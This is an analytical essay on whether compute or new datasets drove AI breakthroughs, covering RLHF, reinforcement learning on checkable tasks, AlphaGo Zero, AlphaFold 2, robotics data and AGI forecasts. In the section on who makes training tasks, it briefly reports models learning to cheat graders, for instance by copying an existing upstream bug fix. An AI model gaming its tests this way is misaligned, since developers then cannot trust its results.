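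Morris also suggests that some other design would have worked in the transformer's place. He cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network until it matched a transformer trained on the same data. Two well-tuned designs can therefore perform equally well, but an older design might have needed much more compute to do so. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the transformer had a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM in 2023. With compute growing fivefold a year, that amounts to a delay of almost four years, so the same data might have produced the same breakthrough later without the transformer.

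### Learning from people's preferences

Training on preferences is older than InstructGPT. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two video clips looked better. OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. The model writes answer A, which gives three clear steps, and answer B, which wanders into the history of carpets. A person marks A as better. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts such choices:

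P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5, it predicts that people will prefer A 73 percent of the time. Whenever someone prefers B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. The language model then writes many new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers subtract a penalty from the score when the language model moves too far from its original behaviour, because otherwise it may produce strange text that happens to score highly.

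Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, trained InstructGPT using people's rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

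This is probably the best evidence for Morris's view. A small amount of new data changed what people could do with a language model, and OpenAI needed little new compute to use it. But people were judging how well the models followed instructions, and the small model didn't know more than GPT-3. Nearly everything either model knew came from the earlier training on text.

### Learning from checked answers

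Reasoning models learn from problems whose answers a program can check, so nobody has to write out a solution. Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5, which is 1. The model writes eight attempts, each with its own reasoning, and the program checks only the final answers. Two are right and score 1, while the other six score 0, so the average is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each score, which gives the right attempts 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more probable and the steps in the wrong ones less probable.

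In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a model trained this way, had improved from 15.6 to 71 percent on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, points out that in language models, learning from rewards worked best on tasks with clearly right or wrong answers.

Other tasks need a training environment. In a programming task, the model gets a copy of software with a bug and the tools to edit and run it. The grader then runs a set of tests. Companies also build imitations of Excel, Airbnb and the Bloomberg terminal in which models practise office work. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people who make or use such environments.

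A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail or all succeed, because then no attempt is better than the average. Several of the people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. At 2 percent, 64 attempts have a 73 percent chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.98⁶⁴). At 0.1 percent, the chance is 6 percent, and reaching 73 percent would take about 1,300 attempts. A laboratory can therefore use more compute to train a model on harder tasks, but the compute needed rises quickly as the success rate falls.

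The need for some early successes also helps explain the timing of this breakthrough. Verifiers were available long before it, since compilers have existed since the 1950s and calculators for longer. Language models that could sometimes solve hard problems came much later, and building one took both web text and an enormous amount of compute.

### Who makes the examples?

Compute produces most of the examples in this kind of training, as it did for the Atari player. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens, or $480 per task in each training run. A laboratory that uses the task in five runs spends $2,400, and the model writes 160 million tokens over 320 attempts. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if laboratories decide that cheap tasks waste expensive computing. But Barber and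 Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, so laboratories may well spend more on the attempts than on the task.

People still have to supply the problems and a reliable way to check the answers. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a laboratory might discard a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time, so better models need a steady supply of harder tasks. Models also learn to cheat. A model asked to fix a bug may find a later version of the software in which a programmer has already fixed it, and copy that fix. If the grader misses this, more compute will only make the model better at cheating. Barber and Denain conclude that a shortage of good tasks could waste much of the compute that laboratories use for this training.

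### AlphaGo Zero and the rules of Go

In some fields, most clearly the board game Go, people need to write a program that checks results perfectly only once. DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned partly from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, and a later version beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

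AlphaGo Zero's network took in a position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move in training, the program used the network to explore 1,600 continuations. This search usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to give higher probabilities to the moves the search favored and to predict the winners of the finished games. The improved network made later searches stronger, which in turn provided better moves to train on.

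AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. It had explored around 1.6 trillion continuations in training, assuming about 200 moves a game. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

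A large dataset of human games was available, but the program did better without it. This is hard to explain if new datasets drive the breakthroughs.

The rules of Go work like an unlimited dataset, since anyone can use them to generate new positions and find out who won. They are exact, take very little compute to simulate and always settle the result. Nursing and running a shop have no such rules, which helps explain why computers mastered Go long before most ordinary work. But the rules are many centuries old, so they can't explain why the breakthrough came in 2017. A defender of the data-centred view might still call them a dataset, but if the word covers anything from which a computer can generate examples, the claim that breakthroughs depend on datasets becoming available is almost impossible to test. It is more useful to say that Go needed a way to check who won, which had long existed,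 and enough compute and a good enough algorithm to use it.

Mathematical proof resembles Go in this respect, because the language Lean lets a computer check every step. DeepMind has reported that its system AlphaProof learned by trying to prove about 80 million statements that another model had translated into Lean. Less is public about how the systems behind the proofs of 2026 were trained. In October, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* described an algorithm whose core an internal Claude model had found with no human input, though this doesn't mean that the model was trained without human data. In November, Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The public accounts mostly cover the proofs and how they were checked, with little about the tasks, human-written proofs and amounts of compute used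 in training, so these results can't yet count as evidence for either side.

### How much text is left

Reasoning models are still trained first on ordinary text, and Morris thinks developers are running out of it quickly. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and allows for training on the same text several times. They gave an 80 percent chance that developers would come to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

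The date when the stock of text runs out depends on how developers divide their compute between model size and training data. If they follow the 20-token rule, the stock is enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028. If they trained each model on five times as much text as the rule suggests, the stock would last until 2027, and with a hundred times as much, it would have run out in 2025.

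This June 2024 revision is the newest. The first version, from 2022, put the stock of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens and projected that developers would use it all by 2024, according to the summary by Villalobos and colleagues, or by 2026, according to Fortune (2024). The estimate then rose for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as useful as books and scientific papers, which made the stock five times as large. Training on the same text several times also worked better than expected, which multiplied the stock by another two to five. Together these bring 10 trillion to between 100 trillion and 250 trillion. Nearly all of the increase came from learning how to use existing text, which is a good reason not to treat 300 trillion as a fixed limit.

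Among open models, Kimi K2 (2025) trained on 15.5 trillion tokens and Qwen3 (2025) on 36 trillion. Qwen3's total is about 12 percent of the estimated stock of text, so three more doublings would use nearly all of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how much text their leading models use, and those models may have used more.

Video could add to the supply. Morris cites a figure of 500 hours uploaded to YouTube every minute and calls this much more data than all the text on the internet. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as roughly 30 tokens, which would mean YouTube gains about 28 trillion tokens a year. At that rate, it would take more than ten years of uploads to equal the estimated stock of text. Encoding each image in more detail would raise the token count, but it is uncertain how much a language model would learn from video at either level of detail.

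### Using compute to stretch the text

Developers who run short of text can still make their models larger. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with 300 trillion tokens, larger models could bring as much improvement as increasing compute by up to a hundredfold with plentiful text. After that, the gains level off.

Another option is to go through the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out how quickly repeated text loses its value. Let U be the number of different tokens and R the number of passes after the first. The repeated text is then worth as much as this many new tokens:

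D′ = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

| Passes through the text | Worth, in passes through new text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

Four passes over a corpus are almost as good as one pass over four times as much text. Forty passes take ten times as much compute as four passes but are worth only about four times as much. By this formula, repetition cannot make a corpus worth more than about 16 times its size.

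However, the limit depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With ordinary training, models eventually began to memorise the text as the number of passes and the model size increased. The researchers reduced this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training; the best setting was about 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. They estimated that these methods together could match the standard approach with about a fifth of the text. A single smaller model trained to imitate the group kept 83 percent of the benefit from averaging.

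A fivefold reduction in the data needed for training would matter a great deal to a laboratory that had run out of text. But Qwen3 trained on 180,000 times as many tokens as Kim and colleagues used, and nobody knows whether the reduction would be as large at that scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) is consistent with Kim and colleagues' result, since its models did best without a filter when compute was ample.

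Developers can also use compute to write new text, called synthetic data. Microsoft trained phi-1 (2023), a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 6 billion tokens of selected web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6 percent of the problems in a standard programming test, which was unusually good for such a small model.

Kimi K2's developers compared synthetic text with simple repetition. They trained a model on a collection of factual text in three ways and then asked it short factual questions.

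| Training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original text, 10 passes | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version, 10 passes | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions, 1 pass each | 28.9% |

The number of passes was the same in each case, so the gain came from varying the wording. Rewriting also takes little compute. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so writing a trillion tokens with a similar model takes 2 × 32 billion × 1 trillion = 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, about 2 percent of the compute used to train Kimi K2.

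Rewriting an article helps a model remember what it says but adds no new facts. Villalobos and colleagues judged in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably helped only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and programming. These are also the areas where a program can check the text before a model learns from it.

### What laboratories spend

In 2024, laboratories spent far more on compute than on data. Villalobos and colleagues expected this to reverse if data became the main limit, and suggested treating such a reversal as a sign that it had.

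The figures for compute are fairly reliable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) takes its number from the documents for Anthropic's planned stock listing, and You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, covers the following quarter. The figures for data are much rougher. *Feeding the machine*, an article on the companies that sell training data, relies on estimates from investors and people in the industry. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) repeats an estimate by Forbes.

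| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure, January to June 2026 | $8.9 billion |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure, July to September 2026 | nearly $10 billion |
| OpenAI, compute for research and development, 2026 (projected) | about $19 billion |
| All laboratories, training data, one year | more than $10 billion |
| Anthropic, environments, one year (discussed in 2025) | more than $1 billion |
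| Six largest Chinese laboratories, US data-labelling firms, one year | about $500 million |

The third and fifth rows come from Barber and Denain. Anthropic may have spent much less on environments than it discussed spending. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending with the main sellers of programming and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year.

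Some of the compute goes to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. If research and training took the same 60 percent share of compute spending in the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent about $11 billion on them. Even the full $1 billion for environments would be less than a tenth of that.

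So the reversal hasn't happened. This suggests compute is still the larger constraint, because a laboratory that expected more from a dollar of data than from a dollar of chips would shift its spending to data. But a shortage that money is slow to fix wouldn't show up in spending. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts was fairly easy, and the hard part was managing them and checking their work. Laboratories also get most of their web text for little or nothing, so its price doesn't indicate its value.

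### Forethought's case that data will slow progress without stopping it

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) looks further ahead, to a time when AI systems do most AI research. It considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which such systems improve their own software faster and faster while the number of chips stays roughly constant. The essay, published in September, divides data shortages into three kinds:

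- **Quantity**: too few examples of a kind the developer already has, such as more Wikipedia articles.
- **Quality**: too few examples that show the same skills at a higher level, such as expert solutions to hard mathematics problems.
- **Coverage**: no examples of a skill at all, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

Forethought expects the quantity of data to matter least during the explosion. Better software, by definition, achieves the same ability with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

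Quality is a bigger problem. Developers have improved their data mainly by drawing on human knowledge, for example by paying former investment bankers to build financial models. That gets harder once AI models are better than the best experts, because nobody is left to copy. Forethought thinks it plausible that better data accounts for much of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress, and Patel and Han's experiment also suggests this. If so, forecasts that extend the past rate of progress may overestimate future progress. But models trained on checked answers can already produce results better than any human example, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

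When AI systems invent new methods, training data covers those methods poorly. Current models understand the transformer because people have written millions of explanations, questions and programs about it. A method invented last week would have only a few papers about it, and current models learn poorly from so little text. Forethought calls the extra effort needed to make up for this a "paradigm tax".

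Its main argument is that each of these problems slows every step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 4, 2 and 1 months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if the shortages more than doubled the length of the whole explosion.

The conclusion depends heavily on the proportion staying constant. If the first step took 1.5 times as long, the second 3 times and the third 6 times, each would take 6 months, and progress wouldn't accelerate. That could happen if each new method had less in common with anything people have written about. Forethought answers that AI systems would by then have found ways to learn from fewer examples, which would end the problem. One reader replied that the explosion might not start without such an advance, because judging which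 research is promising requires learning quickly from limited experience. The essay also accepts that, before the explosion, a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

Its forecast for the rest of the economy depends on the same advance. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and surroundings for four months, which would give AI systems more than 300 years of experience. At 2,000 working hours a year and 30 tokens a second, 300 years comes to about 65 billion tokens. That is far more than any person needs to learn a job, but less than 0.2 percent of the text Qwen3 was trained on.

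## 2018 to 2026: protein structure and robotics compared

Researchers in every field can rent the same chips, so a field that lags for years is probably short of something other than compute. Protein structure prediction and robotics are useful to compare because Google's laboratories worked on both in the same years. Biologists had built a large public archive of protein structures, while almost nobody had recorded robots at work. By 2020 a program could predict the shapes of most proteins nearly as accurately as an experiment, but in 2026 robots still struggled to tie a rubbish bag. In *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, an IBM newsletter article, Davison attributes the lag in robotics to a lack of data, arguing that computer vision had ImageNet and language models had Wikipedia, but robotics is "still waiting for its moment".

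### AlphaFold 2 and the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids quickly from genes, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. Since 1971 they have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of different proteins with known structures as around 100,000. At a year each, that is roughly 100,000 years of work. Biologists did this work for their own research, so imminent success in AI doesn't explain why the archive exists, and the same is true of the Canadian Hansard.

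The field also had a trusted test, a contest called CASP. Every two years since 1994, it has asked teams to predict protein structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Predictions improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and teams still could not predict the structures of difficult proteins, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won in 2018. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that it scored 52.8 on proteins unlike any with a known structure, against 36.6 for the next team. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 on the whole contest, against 92.1 for the runner-up, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

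These scores measure how far a team stands above that year's average entry, so they can't be compared directly between years. Errors measured as distances are easier to interpret. AlphaFold 2's median error in 2020 was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 ångströms.

DeepMind needed little compute for this by the standards of 2020. Training one model took about 11 days (950,000 seconds) on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips, each capable of roughly 6 × 10¹³ operations a second. Even at top speed, that comes to

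128 × 6 × 10¹³ × 950,000 ≈ 7 × 10²¹ FLOP

GPT-3, from the same year, used more than 40 times as much compute. DeepMind trained five final models and an earlier one to help prepare the data, but all six together would have used about a seventh of GPT-3's compute.

AlphaFold 2 also relied on a second kind of data, the amino-acid sequences of related proteins. For example, a mouse protein might have a large amino acid at position 12 and a small one at position 80, while the fish version has the reverse. If many species show the same exchange, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, since changing only one would have spoiled the fit. Researchers can find such a pattern without knowing the shape of any of these proteins. BFD, one of the databases AlphaFold 2 searched, covered 2.2 billion sequences, many from microbes in soil and seawater.

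Jumper and colleagues tested how much these databases mattered by removing some of their sequences and rerunning the finished models on the contest proteins. They measured accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Databases removed | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| BFD | 0.4 points |
| MGnify, another large collection from environmental samples | 0.7 points |
| Both | 6.1 points |

The two databases could largely substitute for each other, so removing either one made little difference on average. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins, but it fell by more than 20 points for a few. It also fell sharply when AlphaFold 2 had fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than 100 added little.

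### Why the archive did not bring the result sooner

The Protein Data Bank grew steadily for decades while predictions for difficult proteins barely improved. Comparing the two AlphaFolds shows most clearly that a shortage of structures wasn't holding predictions back. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 only on structures released by 30 April 2018, about when the 2018 contest began. Its improvement over the first AlphaFold therefore didn't come from training on newer structures, although it could look up some newer ones when making a prediction. Rival teams had access to the same archive, and several also used the BFD sequence database, so AlphaFold 2's lead in 2020 came mainly from its method and perhaps partly from compute.

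The first AlphaFold estimated the distances between pairs of amino acids, much as a network processes an image, and a separate procedure turned the distances into a shape. AlphaFold 2 uses one network to predict the positions of the atoms from the sequences. The network repeatedly updates its information about each pair of amino acids, using triangles to check whether the distances are consistent. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. The network also feeds its finished prediction back in to refine it. Jumper and colleagues credit this built-in geometry with letting the network learn "far more efficiently from the limited data" in the archive.

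DeepMind also used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences. It kept the predictions that the network rated as reliable and trained the final network on these and the archive's real structures together. This improved accuracy considerably, whereas Banko and Brill's guessed labels had barely helped in 2001.

The method was the last input to arrive, but it couldn't have worked much earlier. AlphaFold 2 used about 10,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, so no laboratory would have trained it in 2012. By 2018, judging by Epoch AI's list of large models, researchers had already trained a model with a similar amount of compute. BFD's builders collected most of its sequences in 2017. Only the decades of experiments were in place long before, and *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) describes the results of adding machine learning to them as "explosive". The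 archive of their results was necessary, but its growth doesn't explain why the breakthrough came in 2020.

### Goldberg's 100,000 years

A robot that folds towels has to learn which motor commands lead to a folded towel. Videos of people folding towels don't contain those commands. The usual way to get them is teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers a robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and joint movements.

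In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the amount of robotics data with the amount used to train large text and image models. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images. This is reasonable, since reading 15 trillion tokens at 240 words a minute, without sleep, would take about 89,000 years. The table also includes a simulated dataset that Understanding AI describes.

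| Collection | Years | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images used to train a large model | 100,000 | 880 million |
| Package-sorting robots from Ambi Robotics, over four years | 22 | 190,000 |
| Largest reported teleoperation dataset, mid-2025 | about 1 | 9,000 |
| Simulated handling of objects, Allen Institute for AI, 2026 | 0.65 | 5,704 |

Goldberg remarks that at the current rate of data collection a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years, but the rate could rise. A dataset that started with 1 year of data and doubled every year would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel wrote in June 2026 of "millions of hours" of robot demonstrations. Two million hours would be 228 years of data, only nine doublings short of 100,000. However, Patel gave no source and seems to have been counting many companies' recordings together.

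The estimate also assumes that a robot needs as much robot data as a language model needs text. Goldberg chose language models as the standard because they work, and nobody knows whether robots will need more or less. AlphaFold 2 needed only about 100,000 protein structures because its designers built geometry into the model and it could also draw on billions of sequences.

### Ways around the shortage

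The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists. Some want to collect far more data to train humanoid robots, while others would rely on "good old-fashioned engineering". Goldberg accepts that learning from data will win eventually, but thinks engineered robots should come first. A robot that sorts packages well enough to earn money also collects data, which can teach it related skills such as stacking. Ambi's robots and Waymo's driverless taxis work this way. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has a financial interest in this approach, but the 22 years of recordings show that it can produce data. The recordings lack variety, however, because they all come from handling packages.

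Simulation turns compute into data, as it did for Go. It works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips but poorly for hands, because a grip depends on friction and tiny changes of shape that are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. The contrast between legs and hands is better evidence for the data-centred view than the contrast between robotics and proteins, because the same laboratories and chips were available for legs and hands. But progress on hands may have been slower simply because they are harder to control.

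Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the project at the Allen Institute for AI, told Understanding AI that enough variety in the simulated scenes could overcome their mismatch with reality. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a robotics blog post, more cautiously predicts that simulation will reduce the need for real recordings but not replace them.

Video offers much more material. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage. That is probably far too low, since the upload rate Morris cites would add 30,000 years of footage every year. But it is hard to recover exact finger movements from flat images.

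In a newer approach, a model generates the video. The AI researcher Peike Li describes DreamGen, in which a person demonstrates a single pick-and-place task and a video model then generates videos of the robot doing other things in other rooms. After training on these videos, the robot performed 22 behaviours that nobody had shown it. Each doubling of the number of generated examples raised the success rate by about the same amount. Li points out that producing this data takes compute instead of an operator's time.

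Sartor and Thompson (2024) analyzed 327 research papers and found that robots' performance improved with more data, larger models and more compute. Because these three usually increase together, the finding doesn't show which one robotics lacks.

According to Epoch AI, the largest AI models for robots that handle objects used about 1 percent as much training compute in August 2025 as the largest AI models overall. Many came from companies that also train much larger models, so Epoch AI infers that these companies couldn't put more compute to good use in robotics. It names scarce data as a key constraint and says limited hardware may also play a role, but it bases this on experts' opinions and public comments, not experiments.

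| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, one model | 2020 | at most 7 × 10²¹ |
| OpenVLA, for robot arms | 2024 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| π0.5, for household robots | 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² |
| GR00T-N1.5, for humanoids | 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| Grok 4, a language model | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

All three robot models used more compute than AlphaFold 2, although most of it went into the language and image models they were built on. The robotics part of GR00T-N1.5 alone took about 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as all six AlphaFold 2 models together. A lack of compute therefore can't fully explain why robotics fell behind protein structure. Epoch AI's figures leave out the compute used to make data, which can be large. Nvidia's Cosmos family of models generated training examples for an earlier GR00T, and the largest Cosmos model used about 20 times as much compute as that GR00T.

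Patel gives a reason to doubt that hardware is the main limit: a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours, so the robot's body must be capable of more than its software can do. But the person needs so few examples that the learning algorithm also seems to be at fault. The size of a "data gap" depends on the method, and a method that learned as quickly as people do might close much of the gap with existing recordings.

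### Robots that borrow from language models

A result from November 2026 helps test whether robotics must wait for a dataset of its own. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. In a trial of the model at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets from a bin and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed them, with a 96 percent success rate (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026).

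The trial was a proof of concept. Song (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* ("Google launches its most powerful robot model"), notes that Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts, their length or the speed of the line. If there were only 50 attempts, 48 successes would be compatible with a true rate from 87 to 99 percent. Even a true rate of 96 percent would mean 40 failures in every 1,000 attempts.

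The robot needed data for its task, but weeks of preparation were enough because it started from a model that had already learned a great deal elsewhere. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said that performance had improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only slightly on the real line, according to Song. The developers also used Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, to generate simulated training data from real scenes. Google DeepMind had said in July that a smaller model could adapt to an entirely new robot body with a few hours of data, according to The Robot Report.

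Results from July also show the limits of knowledge learned from text and photographs. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that two-fingered grippers succeeded at 74 to 90 percent of their tasks. A humanoid with five-fingered hands succeeded 92 percent of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, but only 36 percent at screwing one in and 44 percent at tying a rubbish bag. The model could presumably identify the light bulb in every attempt, so the failures were more likely in the fine movements, which text and photographs don't record.

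In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how well general language models with no training in robotics could control robots. Models that chose each movement of a simulated arm completed at most 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks, and none could make a collapsed humanoid stand up. Newer models were often better at direct control, though not consistently. Models did much better when they gave instructions to a controller already trained to move the robot, but on the arm tasks the controller usually did better on its own than with a language model supervising it. Language models could therefore do some of a robot's planning, but the controller had to learn the movements separately.

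Transfer weakens the claim that each field must wait for its own dataset, at least if that dataset must be as large as the web. AlphaFold 2 is an earlier example, since biologists had collected its billions of protein sequences for purposes other than predicting shapes. Robots can get their knowledge of objects and instructions from text and images, so they need fewer recordings of their own. Transfer also supports the view that compute drove the breakthroughs, because if larger general models need fewer recordings for each new task, more compute can open up a field without a new dataset. So far, transfer has worked best for simple grips in predictable surroundings, where the least data was missing.

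### Differences that the comparison can't remove

Robotics may lag behind protein structure prediction because it is harder. A program can spend hours finding a protein's shape, and there is usually one main shape to find, whereas a robot has to act while objects slip and people walk past. Controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but language models managed one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so Berman and colleagues paused their simulator between commands. The models were too slow, partly for lack of compute, but more chips for training wouldn't fix that.

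Protein predictions are also faster to score than robots. A computer can compare a predicted structure with the true one in moments, and CASP gives every team the same proteins. Testing a robot requires a physical attempt, and laboratories use different robots, objects and rooms. Protein researchers could therefore identify better methods more quickly, even if both fields had the same amount of data. Funding is less likely to explain robotics' lag, since investors put $500 million into one robot company, Agile Robots, in the same week as the Mercedes-Benz results. But robotics may have attracted such sums only recently.

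The test that removed sequence databases from AlphaFold 2 avoids all of these problems because it changed only the data and kept the network, proteins, scoring and training compute the same. Scores barely fell for most proteins but dropped by more than 20 points for a few. Data mattered much more where it was scarce than where it was already plentiful.

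## Using compute or data as the unit of trials in forecasts of AGI

One way to estimate when AGI will arrive is to count how much of some input researchers have used without success, and how much more they will soon use. The estimate depends on which input the forecaster counts. Davidson made the fullest forecast of this kind in 2021, for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how many researchers and how much compute the field used each year, and that nobody has built AGI. The forecast leaves out what AI systems can do, so Davidson offered it as a starting point to adjust using other evidence.

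### From failures to a probability

Davidson began with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Each day is a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. The rule estimates that chance by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the share of successes. For AGI, each year is a trial, and all 64 from 1956 to 2020 were failures, so the chance of success in the following year is 1/66. The chance over the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 20 percent.

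The trouble is that the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and 91 percent in their first ten. Davidson therefore kept the one imaginary success, which he calls a virtual success, but added many more imaginary failures. Their number, b, follows from the first-trial probability, the chance of success before anyone has tried:

b = 1/(first-trial probability) − 1

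After k real failures, the next trial fails with probability (b + k)/(b + k + 1). Multiplying these probabilities over the next n trials cancels almost everything and leaves (b + k)/(b + k + n). The chance of at least one success is therefore

n / (b + k + n)

Davidson prefers a first-trial probability of 1/300 for a calendar year, so b is 299. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2 percent. Without the 64 years of failure it would have been 5.1 percent, so those years are weak evidence against AGI arriving soon.

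The first-trial probability matters much more, and it is largely a matter of judgement. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Davidson based it on how often researchers had achieved comparable goals, including developing ambitious technologies and proving well-known mathematical conjectures. He considered values from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable, which gives 1.5 to 8.9 percent.

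### Compute as the unit

Davidson also defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop one AI system. He chose percentages because he was unsure even how many orders of magnitude of compute AGI would require. If every additional FLOP had the same chance of success, nearly all the probability would fall within a range of one or two orders of magnitude.

This definition assumes that larger training runs raise the level of AI technology and that each 1 percent rise in that level is equally likely to produce AGI. Davidson writes that it "embraces the specific hypothesis" that compute used on individual systems drives progress. The forecast therefore can't be evidence for that hypothesis.

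His results in 2021 for the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 were:

| Trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Compute gives the highest central estimate mainly because Davidson expected chips to become much cheaper and companies to spend more on them, which would bring many trials in a short time.

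The calculation is easier to follow in orders of magnitude, each of which contains about 231 steps of 1 percent. Changing the step size multiplies n, b and k by the same number, which doesn't change the answer. Davidson assumed that the price of compute had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude since 1956. Spending on the largest run had risen from an assumed $1 to the $4.6 million that GPT-3 cost, another 6.7 orders, so k is 17.7. He expected the price to fall by 2 more orders by 2036. Spending would rise to $100 million in his cautious case, adding 1.34 orders, or to $100 billion in his aggressive case, adding 4.34. So n is 3.34 or 6.34.

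Finding b takes two conversions. Davidson assumed that the total research done in a typical field grows by 4.3 percent a year. Over 299 years it would grow by 5.47 orders of magnitude. He then needed an exchange rate, X, for how many doublings of compute have the same chance of producing AGI as one doubling of total research. That gives

b = 5.47 × X

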